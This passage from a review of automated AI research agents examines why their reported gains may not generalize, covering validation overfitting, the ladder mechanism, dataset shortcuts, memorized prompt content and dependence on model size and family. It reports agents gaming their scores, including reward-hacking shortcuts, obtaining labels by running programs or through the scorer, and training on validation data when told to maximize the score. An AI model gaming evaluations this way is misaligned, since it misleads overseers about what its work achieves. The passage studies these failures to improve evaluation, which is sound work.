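Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu tested an explanation for results like these in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They suspected that a successful method can usually be described briefly, and that a brief description can't contain much information about the validation set.

Their argument starts from a bound. Suppose the validation set can affect the final model only through a message $m$ from a list $\mathcal{M}$ of possible messages, which someone wrote down before looking at the data. Each message leads to one model $h_m$. With $n$ validation examples and errors between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every model on the list satisfies

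$$\left|\hat R_{D_{\text{val}}}(h_m)-R(h_m)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_{D_{\text{val}}}$ is the validation risk and $R$ the true risk. The square root of a logarithm appears again, as in the best-of-$N$ bound, but $|\mathcal{M}|$ counts every model the agent could have ended up with, including those it never tried. The voting agent could have reversed its 150 lists in $2^{150}$ different patterns. For 200 questions and $\delta=0.05$, the bound then allows a gap of 52 points, which is no guarantee at all.

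One way to shorten the list is to tell the agent less. Bertran, Roth and Wu adapted the "ladder", a mechanism that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had designed for competition leaderboards. After each attempt, the agent learns only whether the new model beat the best so far. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so with at most $T$ attempts, there are at most

$$\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

patterns of replies that lead to the $j$-th improvement. For the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, that is about 14 million patterns. The logarithm of 14 million is only 16.5, and with 5,000 validation examples the bound guarantees, at 95% confidence, that the score is within 4.7 points of the truth. The ladder also defeats the voting trick, because a list of random guesses seldom beats the best so far and the reply "no improvement" reveals very little.

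On all eight datasets in the study, agents on the ladder matched or slightly beat the held-out performance of agents that saw full numerical scores, so they apparently had little need for exact scores. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy never differed by more than 1.9 points. A tighter version of the bound, which applies to classification, allowed between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the improvement.

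The second experiment tested how much information a finished method contains. An agent searched with ordinary scores. Each time it reached a new best, another agent read its log and described the method in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then trained a model using only this description and the training data, without access to the validation set or the original code. If that model matched the original, the useful lessons from the validation set must have fit into 32 tokens. One description of an image classification method, written under a looser limit of 64 tokens, lists little more than the network's layers, dropout rate, learning rate and batch size.

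The fresh agents succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, on tasks ranging from predicting income from census records to training a language model. All three failures were in image classification. Fresh agents given a blank description did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the descriptions contained useful information.

The test for success was lenient, however. A model passed if its validation score came within 5% of the original's, so a copy with 89.3% accuracy could pass if the original had 94%. The guarantee for 32 tokens is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a gap of about 20 points, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge that this treatment makes the guarantee loose. Their more direct evidence is that held-out scores closely followed validation scores throughout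 the search on all eight datasets under ordinary scoring.

Large validation sets explain part of this. They had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except in the language-modeling task, which used five million tokens of text. With 5,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 300 methods that guess at random would score only about 2 points too high, so picking the best method could not have inflated the score much. But an agent that combined 300 lists of guesses by majority vote could still have gained nearly 8 points. The small gaps therefore suggest that the agents were not gradually learning the answers to the validation set. These gaps do not conflict with the 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang found, because they used only 16 questions.

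To check that their test could fail, Bertran, Roth and Wu tried to make agents overfit. They let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. On five of the datasets they also made the validation set smaller. The agents trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents, this time with descriptions of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce any of those 38. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so the test raised 6 false alarms. Detecting all 38 is impressive, but the overfitting was blatant, since a model that has trained on the validation examples has an advantage that no short description can pass on. The test would miss a lucky seed worth two points, because the difference would fall within the 5% margin.

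A more important limit is that in every task, the validation and held-out data came from the same distribution, and for most tasks they were random halves of one evaluation set. The study shows that agents seldom fit the particular sample they are scored on, but it didn't test how their methods do on other datasets. A method that exploits a quirk of one dataset would pass the reproduction test easily. In the earlier example of web pages that share a legal notice, the advice "add a component that copies long passages" takes about ten tokens. A fresh agent following it would get the same improvement on held-out pages from those sites, but none on other text.

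### Freezing a method and testing it once

Another way to deal with luck is to require a higher score as attempts accumulate. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes experiments with such a correction inside an automated search. It did not produce extra discoveries, but when there was nothing to find, the searches stopped early and reported this. However, the agent can influence a threshold that depends on its own past scores. Suppose the threshold is $\hat\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of the scores so far and $N$ is the number of attempts. After 20 attempts, one more with an exactly average score raises the square root by under 1% but lowers $\hat\sigma$ by 2.5%, so the threshold drops. An agent could therefore make its best result look significant by adding experiments with average scores. The researchers countered this with a minimum spread and a rule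 that the threshold never falls, but these measures hindered the search somewhat.

A simpler approach is to keep the final judgment separate from the search. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) compares automated research to fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many altered inputs to find bugs. An easily computed measure guides the choice of inputs, but a separate, protected check determines whether a result is a bug. Most automated research systems use one score both to guide the search and to judge the final result.

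*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Its agents improved models that predict 36 molecular properties, such as how quickly the body clears a drug, from three benchmark collections. In each search, the agents could change only the molecular features, only the model code, or only the training data, to which they could add outside measurements. When a search ended, the researchers froze the version with the best average validation score, retrained it from scratch, and scored it once on test molecules whose labels no agent had seen. The table shows five of the nine results as average improvements over a strong baseline, so 0.041 means 4.1% better.

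| Collection | What the agents changed | Gain on validation | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 properties) | Model code | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| TDC | Training data | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet (10 properties) | Model code | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Polaris (4 properties) | Model code | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| Polaris | Training data | 0.022 | −0.019 |

Many of the improvements were real. When the researchers chose, for each property, the kind of change that did best on validation, the average test gains were 0.042 for Polaris, 0.013 for TDC and 0.011 for MoleculeNet. These were between a quarter and two-thirds of the validation gains. Results for individual properties varied much more. Adding outside data on which drugs a particular liver enzyme breaks down improved the test score for that property by 17%. A change to the model for Caco-2, a measure of how well drugs pass through intestinal cells,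 improved the validation score by 13% but made the test score 9% worse.

Ning and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.041 to 0.003 to selection luck, since the winner was the best of 100 attempts on small validation sets. They attribute the drop from 0.022 to −0.019 to distribution shift, because the added measurements came from laboratory tests that did not match the Polaris test data and so made the model's predictions worse. A filter had removed any outside molecules that also appeared in the test set, so leaked answers cannot explain the validation gain.

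The explanation for the Polaris data seems plausible, but the researchers' own figures cast doubt on the one for TDC. If luck built up over the search, the gap between validation and test should have widened as attempts accumulated. They scored seven successive versions of the model code on the test set and found a gap of 0.035 for the earliest and 0.033 for the latest. Between those versions, the validation gain rose by 0.014 and the test gain by 0.016, so the later improvements carried over fully to the test set. The gap already present in the earliest version could be due to a lucky start or to a lasting difference between the validation and test molecules, since the benchmark is designed to put molecules with different core structures in its test set.

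Testing once on fresh data removes the bias that comes from choosing a winner, but not the noise in the test. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of a loop on 64 fresh questions, the estimated gain was right on average but typically off by about 6 points. A single test also can't identify the cause of a failure. To find the cause, Ning and colleagues would need a second set of unused molecules that resemble the validation molecules. If the TDC gain disappeared on that set too, it was luck, but if it held up, the agents had found something that works for one group of molecules and fails for another.

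## Patterns in a dataset that predict the right answer

Testing on new examples from the same source can show that a high score was luck, but not that a method relies on a pattern found throughout that source. Such patterns come from the way people build datasets. To build a dataset for telling two classes apart, people often get the examples of each class from different places or by different procedures. Any trace of where or how an example was obtained then predicts its label, even if that trace has nothing to do with the task.

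These traces can be very strong. One widely used news collection pairs 21,417 real articles from the Reuters news agency with 23,481 articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a classifier on only each article's subject tag. It separated real from fake articles perfectly because the two classes never share a tag. The text also predicts the class, since "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

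Removing the obvious traces made little difference. A text classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy in finding the fake articles, at most 1) of 0.994. After Verma deleted the agency's name and all duplicate articles, the score was 0.981. Removing the 1,000 most informative words as well lowered it to 0.926. News agencies and websites write differently, down to how often they use "said" or "video", so deleting a short list of items could not make the classes look alike.

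### Two shortcuts from April 2026

Wen and colleagues knew about this danger when they built the mathematics and code tasks for their study of weak teachers and strong students. They made sure that a model could not solve the tasks by remembering its training data. They balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, and they collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the label. Their agents found other patterns that none of the researchers had predicted.

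On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. According to Anthropic, it then bypassed the teacher and had the strong model always choose the most common answer. Suppose the strong model has to judge eight solutions to a problem, which end in 42, 42, 42, 42, 17, 36, 50 and 12. If it marks the four 42s correct and the others incorrect, it will probably be right about all eight without checking any algebra, because correct solutions must reach the same answer and wrong ones usually don't.

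People use the same idea deliberately when they sample many answers from a model and keep the most common one. The rule can therefore work beyond one dataset, but it needs many solutions to each problem and fails when the solvers tend to make the same mistake. Researchers also can't use it to learn anything about learning from a weak teacher.

On code, an agent worked out how to group the programs by the language model that wrote them, and which groups contained more correct programs. Suppose half the programs come from models that are right 75% of the time and half from models that are right 25% of the time. Labeling every program from the first group of models correct and every program from the second incorrect gives 75% accuracy without checking whether any program works. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

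Ranking the groups takes very little information. A teacher that is right only 60% of the time would label 55% of the programs in the better group correct ($0.75\times0.6+0.25\times0.4$) and 45% of those in the worse group. With 1,000 programs in each group, a ten-point difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

The precautions did not prevent this and may have helped cause it. If one model had written all the programs, there would have been no groups to find. Balancing the labels at each difficulty sets how many programs are correct, but not which models wrote them. If only the best models can solve the hardest problems, then the correct half of a balanced set of hard programs must come from those models, which ties authorship more closely to the label. The researchers could also have balanced the labels within each model's programs, but only after learning that authorship mattered.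 They patched their tasks, but the agents found new ways around the patches.

Wen and colleagues list both shortcuts as reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without solving the intended problem. The shortcuts are still quirks, because the patterns are real and the scorer measured the predictions correctly. Some agents also cheated by getting labels directly, either by running the programs or through the scorer.

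### Why the harder problems did not expose them

Methods built on such patterns also scored well on the out-of-distribution splits, which contained different or harder problems. The patterns were in the solutions, which the researchers presumably collected in the same way for every split. Correct answers to a hard problem still match each other, and a program that solves a hard problem still has the style of the model that wrote it.

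An invented example shows how misleading such a split can be. Models A and B wrote 1,000 easy programs, half of them correct. A wrote 400 of the correct programs and 100 of the incorrect ones, so the rule "A's programs are correct and B's are not" gets 800 right. The two models also wrote 1,000 harder programs, again half correct. A wrote 380 of the correct ones and 120 of the incorrect ones, so the rule gets 760 right. Another dataset contains 1,000 programs by students, and those that resemble A's style are correct exactly as often as those that resemble B's, so the rule gets 500 right, no better than guessing. The table compares the rule with a method that examines what the code does.

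| How the method judges a program | Easy programs by A and B | Harder programs by A and B | Programs by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its author's style | 80% | 76% | 50% |
| By what the code does | 75% | 65% | 70% |

The shortcut's lead grows from 5 points to 11 on the harder split, because difficult code is harder to check but no harder to attribute to its author. An agent that relied on both splits would therefore keep the shortcut with more confidence, and only the students' programs would reverse the ranking.

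The April agents also received feedback from the harder problems, because the PGR that guided them came from test data that included the out-of-distribution split. A shortcut that worked only on the easier problems would have scored worse and probably been discarded, so the search favored shortcuts that worked on both.

### Shortcut learning in ordinary models

Researchers have long studied a similar problem in trained models, called shortcut learning. A model learns whatever feature most easily predicts the labels, and fails on data where that feature no longer predicts them. Verma cites early work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models given only the second sentence did much better than guessing, because its wording correlated with the label.

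An ordinary shortcut passes an out-of-distribution test if the shift leaves the pattern it relies on in place. This weakens the contrast Wen and colleagues draw between their agents' tricks and traditional shortcut learning, which such tests can detect. Verma trained classifiers on older articles from the news collection and tested them on newer ones, in which the publishers' styles had not changed. For the best simple classifier, average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. Testing on different subjects lowered it to 0.9475.

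The shortcut became obvious only on LIAR, a separately built collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The classifiers gave a false statement a higher "fake" score than a true one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so the difference in length may explain some of the failure.

A more capable model had the same problem. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, beat the simple classifier on the ordinary test, but its average precision fell by 12.9 points on the new subjects, compared with 5.2 for the simple classifier. Its validation score was nearly perfect in both cases, so anyone choosing between the two models by validation score would have picked the one whose average precision fell more.

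The same weakness affects current work on AI security. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. With test prompts from the same datasets, a classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn for testing, the figure was 91.2%. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on held-back parts of the same datasets, overstated this measure by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

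Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was enough to know the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. However, the gap was also large on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close it. The classifiers had also learned something real about the prompts, since 91.2% is far better than guessing. A shortcut often accounts for only part of a score, which makes it harder to notice than a complete failure.

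An agent's shortcut differs from a trained model's because it is a procedure. A classifier that has learned the style of model A stores that style in its parameters and is of little use once A's programs disappear. An agent that groups programs by author and finds out which authors are more reliable can do the same with programs by new models, as long as some are more reliable than others. Another shortcut, taking the most common answer, requires no training. Such shortcuts can work on every dataset constructed in a similar way, so a useful test has to change how the examples were produced as well as their subject or difficulty.

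### Memorized facts in an optimized prompt

An automated search that can read its training examples may just copy their answers. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) let an optimizer rewrite the instructions of an AI system that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. In each round, a language model read records of the system's work, with comments on its weakest citations, and revised part of the instructions. The optimizer picked the version that scored best on 24 validation questions. The researchers tested that version on 500 questions about topics the optimizer had never encountered.

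Nearly half of the winning instructions was memorized material that paired training questions with their answers, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". The instructions also included general rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports the claim. The average score on the 500 questions rose from 0.702 to 0.781.

To find out how much the rules contributed, the researchers removed the memorized material and tested the rest on 100 held-out questions. The full version gained 0.083 and the rules alone gained 0.047, so the rules alone produced about 57% of the improvement. That percentage is rough because, with only 100 questions, the 0.036 difference between the two versions could be noise, and even the 0.047 gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

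The memorized facts seem to have been useless, so they probably don't account for the other 43%. On the training questions whose answers the optimizer could have copied, the full version gained 0.090, about as much as it gained on new topics. Some of the memorized facts did not match the official answers. The gain on the validation questions was much larger, at 0.202, and Lumer and colleagues attribute the excess to selection on a small, noisy set.

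Separating the questions by topic is a good check for memorized facts, because the date of one bank's policy cannot answer a question about another company. It is a weaker check of whether the rules are general, because every question used the same news collection and scorer. For example, one rule was to cite only pages from the collection. Following it helps because the scorer counts a link as working only if it leads to a page there, but the rule would make little sense for a system that searches the open web.

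The kind of feedback also mattered. The optimizer's instructions raised the score on new topics by 0.075 when it received comments on each aspect of a citation, but lowered it by 0.021 when it received only a single number. Each figure is an average of just two runs, but there is a plausible explanation. A comment that a page doesn't support a claim suggests a rule that would help on other topics, whereas a low number doesn't show what to change. The April agents also received only a single number from the scorer, although they could study their own training logs and predictions.

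### A good formula replaced by a worse one

A dataset can also mislead an agent by covering too narrow a range. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents noisy measurements and asked for the formula behind them. The agents could check their formulas on a validation set of 384 examples. The final score came from hidden data, half from the same range as the validation set and half from beyond it, where some variables lay up to three times as far from their central values.

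The scores are values of $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. After about seven minutes, an agent running the model Kimi K3 had a fairly simple formula built around the sine of a product of two variables. It scored 0.961 on the development data and, unknown to the agent, 0.593 on the hidden data. The agent then added quadratic, trigonometric and absolute-value terms until the development score reached 0.99979, and submitted the longer formula, which scored −1.354 on the hidden data.

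The development score was close to the limit set by measurement noise, so the formula would probably have scored about as well on fresh data from the same range. The hidden score is the average of two halves, one within that range and one beyond it. If the formula was nearly perfect within the range, it must have scored about −3.7 beyond it.

A textbook approximation fails in the same way. The expression

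$$1-\frac{r^2}{2}+\frac{r^4}{24}$$

stays within 0.02 of $\cos r$ for every $r$ from 0 to 1.5. At $r=4.5$, it gives about 8.0, while the cosine is −0.2. Someone who saw only values up to 1.5 would have almost no reason to prefer the cosine, and might prefer the polynomial if it happened to fit the noise slightly better.

Qin and colleagues describe a similar case in forecasting. An agent running GPT-5.6-Sol reduced its error on the development data from 0.453 to 0.417, while its error on the hidden data rose from 0.545 to 1.049. They chose both cases to illustrate failures, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. In each case, the agent had already found a much better candidate but discarded it because another scored better on the development data. They recommend keeping several candidates with different structures and testing them under conditions different from those in which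 the agent found them.

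## Methods that depend on one model's abilities or size

A method can also depend on the model the agent used to develop it, and testing on new data will not reveal this if every test uses that model. The clearest example comes from human researchers, who found in 2025 that some models became much better at mathematics after training on random rewards, while others gained nothing or got worse. Similarly, a setting that helps a small model or a ten-minute run can hurt a larger model or a longer run.

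### Building on what a model already knows

Much of the training that agents experiment with is elicitation, which relies on abilities the model acquired in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Overlap Density, one of the agents' methods in the April study, reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preference. It represents each training example as a list of numbers taken from inside the strong model, finds the examples with the most similar numbers, and checks whether the teacher gave them the same label. It combines this check with three other signals and trains the student on the best-scoring half of the examples.

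The check works only if those numbers contain information about which reply is better. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time. If examples with the same correct answer lie close together, a correct label matches about 70% of its neighbors' labels and a wrong one about 30%, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the numbers reflect only the topic of the conversation, every label matches about half of its neighbors' labels, and the check picks examples at random.

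Wen and colleagues concluded that how well an idea transfers depends on which of the model's capabilities it exploits. Both of their disappointing results fit this conclusion. The idea that failed on code needed the student to give good answers before training, and the method in the Sonnet 4 trial needed clear preference margins.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried an even simpler method on several models. They made each model begin its answers to MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." The models could not run code, but some often write a short program anyway and predict its output. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

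| Model | Answers that normally contain code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the Python sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 54% | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

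If code and prose each kept their accuracy when the model used them on more problems, moving every answer to code would change the overall accuracy by

$$(1-f)\,(a_{\text{code}}-a_{\text{prose}}),$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that already contain code and the $a$'s are the two accuracies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this gives 0.35 × 32.9, or about 11.5 points, a little less than the 15 points that the sentence added. A model that already wrote code every time would gain nothing, because the first factor would be zero. Qwen2.5-7B is worse with code than without it, so the second factor is negative. Llama never writes code for these problems on its own, and forcing it to do so cost more than half of its accuracy. The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts a loss of under 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which actually lost 19, presumably because the forced opening also changed how the model wrote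 its programs.

An agent that worked only with the Qwen2.5-Math models would have good reason to keep the Python sentence, because the gain is large and appears at both sizes. A test on a second model would also support keeping it, unless that model came from another family.

### Training on random rewards

The study's main experiment used reinforcement learning. In the standard procedure, a model answers each question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the check with less and less informative signals and kept everything else the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with every signal.

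| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Eight more models received the same training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with every reward except the random one, which gave less consistent results. The Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness. OLMo improved clearly only with rewards for correct answers.

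A reward set by coin flip carries no information about which answers are right. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for its group of answers, so a random reward lowers the probability of any given answer as often as it raises it. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a token. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already does often.

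For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that behavior was writing Python. Under random rewards, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to about 95%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of its improvement came from problems on which it switched from prose to code. For Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 94% of the improvement came from problems on which it stopped writing code. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although individual runs still improved or got worse by chance.

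In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation. They argued that the Qwen models had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model. The team then generated new arithmetic problems and found that only training with correct rewards produced steady gains on them.

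Wu and colleagues also found that the model's starting score was too low. The model did much better without the chat format that the developers recommend, and much of the apparent gain from training only raised it to the score it could already reach without that format. The version that Qwen's developers had already trained to follow instructions gained very little. In both cases the model had the ability before the training began, so there was little left to gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the memory explanation and suggests that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

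In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected both clipping and memory as the main cause. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% when trained with random rewards, before its training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. They concluded that only strong models benefit from random rewards.

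Their evidence against memorization is limited, because they acknowledge that the Llama model's base model and teacher had both been exposed to MATH-500. Their theory also explains less than it seems to. They calculate the "damage" from random rewards when $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct as

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

Among 16 answers, correct rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, so all of that advantage is lost. The loss is small for a strong model because it has few mistakes left to learn from. This explains why random rewards do such a model little harm, but not why they help it.

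In the most informative reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training and trained each one further on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. For the copy from near the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards added only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of the next training stage, which used selected, higher-quality text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

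Of the eight runs behind that average, four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the others did much worse. Across twelve copies from this stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three had average gains above 10 points. Because the runs vary so much, luck probably inflated the best of the twelve averages. Still, leaked test questions can't fully explain gains this large on new problems.

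Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later copy on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Because the training material was identical, the difference must come from the models themselves. In another comparison, two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. A model's current score may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a training method will work on it.

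*Checking the Checkers* (2026), an overview of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause an open question and notes that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Memorization probably inflated the MATH-500 results, since rewards unrelated to correctness changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's training data ended. But under all the explanations, the result depends on what the model had learned beforehand.

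This makes it risky to search for new rewards using a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An agent could propose almost any reward and see the model's score rise by 20 points. The gain would persist with new random seeds and on AMC, a second mathematics benchmark on which the random reward also worked. Testing on a Llama or OLMo model would reveal the problem. So would a control run on the same model with coin-flip rewards, which would show how much of the gain came from the new reward.

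### Larger models

Some settings help at one model size and hurt at another. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent spent ten weeks designing an unusual image classifier. It ran about a hundred experiments, first with models of around 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in 10 classes, and then with models of 22 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

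Three of the agent's decisions reversed. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points for the small model and raised it by 0.77 for the larger one. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward slightly less than full confidence, lowered accuracy by 0.13 points at first and later raised it by 0.30. Removing drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training, had raised accuracy by 0.46 points, but it lowered the larger model's accuracy by 0.60.

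All three techniques are ways to stop a model from memorizing its training images, so the reversals aren't three independent discoveries about size. Memorization became a bigger danger because the model had almost four times as many parameters and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class. Either change could explain the reversals. Safdar and Saadeldin say their training procedure also differed between the two stages. The smallest effect, 0.13 points, amounts to 13 images in 10,000 and could easily be noise.

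The agent carried its old settings over to the larger model without comment and re-examined them only after a person told it to retune for the new scale. It then needed several experiments to recover. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the model size, dataset and training length behind every accepted change, and automatically re-testing the most important changes whenever one of these is different. Re-testing the three settings that reversed would have taken about three extra runs.

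Rankings can also stay fairly stable when model size changes. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the best way to filter a pool of 90,000 training examples. They used language models to suggest changes to a "recipe", a sequence of steps such as removing near-duplicates or keeping the examples most relevant to the task. Each full test required fine-tuning a model on the examples the recipe kept, so they allowed only 15 full tests.

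The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on selections of examples from the search with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The selections' rankings on the two models had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Swapping the first and fifth items in a list of ten would give a similar correlation, 0.81. Good selections generally stayed good on the larger model, and weak ones did not become strong. A small model could therefore be used to choose a few candidates, but the final choice would need a test at full size. This was a single check within one model family, so it gives little reason to expect the same between families. In the main experiments, the best single filtering rule was different for each of the three models, and for Llama3.2-1B it was random selection.

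A gain can also shrink steadily as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, re-tested ten optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of data. Researchers had claimed that some of them trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. After careful tuning of every optimizer, including AdamW, the fastest ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A run that takes AdamW 100 hours would take them about 71 hours at the smaller size and 91 at the larger. Testing only at 0.1 billion parameters would correctly identify a faster optimizer but greatly overstate its benefit for a large model. Testing at two or three sizes is enough to show the decline, though not to predict exactly where it ends.

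### Longer training

Research agents usually work with short training runs because they can then try more ideas. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the results hold up in longer runs. The researchers turned Karpathy's loop into a benchmark with nine goals, such as finding the smallest model that still predicts text well enough. Each attempt could train a model for up to ten minutes. They then picked six programs from the searches that had tried to reduce the training time, the amount of training text or the number of updates. They used these programs and the original script to train models from scratch for an hour.

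The improvements lasted well beyond ten minutes. After half an hour, a program from the search for less training text reached 0.9593 bits per byte (lower is better). The original script needed about 48 minutes and nearly 1.8 times as much text to match that score. The four programs from the time and text searches stayed ahead of the original until somewhere between 42 and 51 minutes. By the end of the hour, all six programs were behind, with scores from 0.9365 to 0.9765 against the original's 0.9295.

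The likely cause is the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. Training scripts usually lower it toward the end, which improves the score quickly but means the model learns very little afterwards. Two of the programs had lowered the rate to zero or nearly zero after 24 to 27 minutes, so they could make little use of the remaining half hour.

This also makes the half-hour comparison look better than it should. A script set up for a full hour would probably still have had a high learning rate after 30 minutes, and lowering the rate to finish then would have quickly improved its score. In their optimizer tests, Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during training for this reason, and they recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of their planned runs. A fairer test would compare the agents' programs with an original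 script planned for 30 minutes, and then with one planned for 60, with every learning-rate schedule adjusted to the length of the run.

The underlying ideas did better than the finished programs. The researchers gave an agent a library of discoveries from all nine goals and had it search for a better one-hour model, free to choose and change ideas. The result scored 0.9112, improving on the original's 0.9295 at the same model size. Some of this improvement may come from the new search rather than the library, but it suggests that much of what agents learn from ten-minute runs remains useful once it is adapted to the longer run.

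### Agents and human researchers

Human researchers make the same mistakes. Shao and colleagues wrote that many recent papers on reinforcement learning drew their conclusions mainly or entirely from Qwen models. They re-tested two published methods, one that trains a model on its own most common answers and one that trains it on a single example. Both worked about as well as training with correct rewards on Qwen models, but often did nothing for other model families. Human researchers also developed and published the optimizers whose advantage shrank on larger models.

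These cases show that agents did not introduce the problem, but they don't show whether agents' methods have it more often than people's methods do. To measure that, researchers would need to give people and agents the same problem, amount of computing and number of attempts, then test both sets of methods on models that neither group had used. Safdar and Saadeldin had no human comparison of this kind, and they consider it the experiment most likely to strengthen or overturn their conclusions. The April study did compare people with agents, but the people tuned known methods while the agents invented new ones.

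For now, agents seem likely to do worse than human researchers. They try far more variations on a single model, which gives them more chances to find something that works only there. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also didn't reconsider its old settings when the model changed, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have retuned at least some of them. When human researchers' methods had this problem, other groups discovered it by trying the methods on different models. An agent working alone doesn't get this check unless someone builds such re-tests into its loop.

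Agents have an advantage in re-testing old results, which is tedious and earns a researcher little credit. An automated loop can make re-testing compulsory and run it overnight. Safdar and Saadeldin propose this but have not yet tried it.

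## How the agent's search narrows

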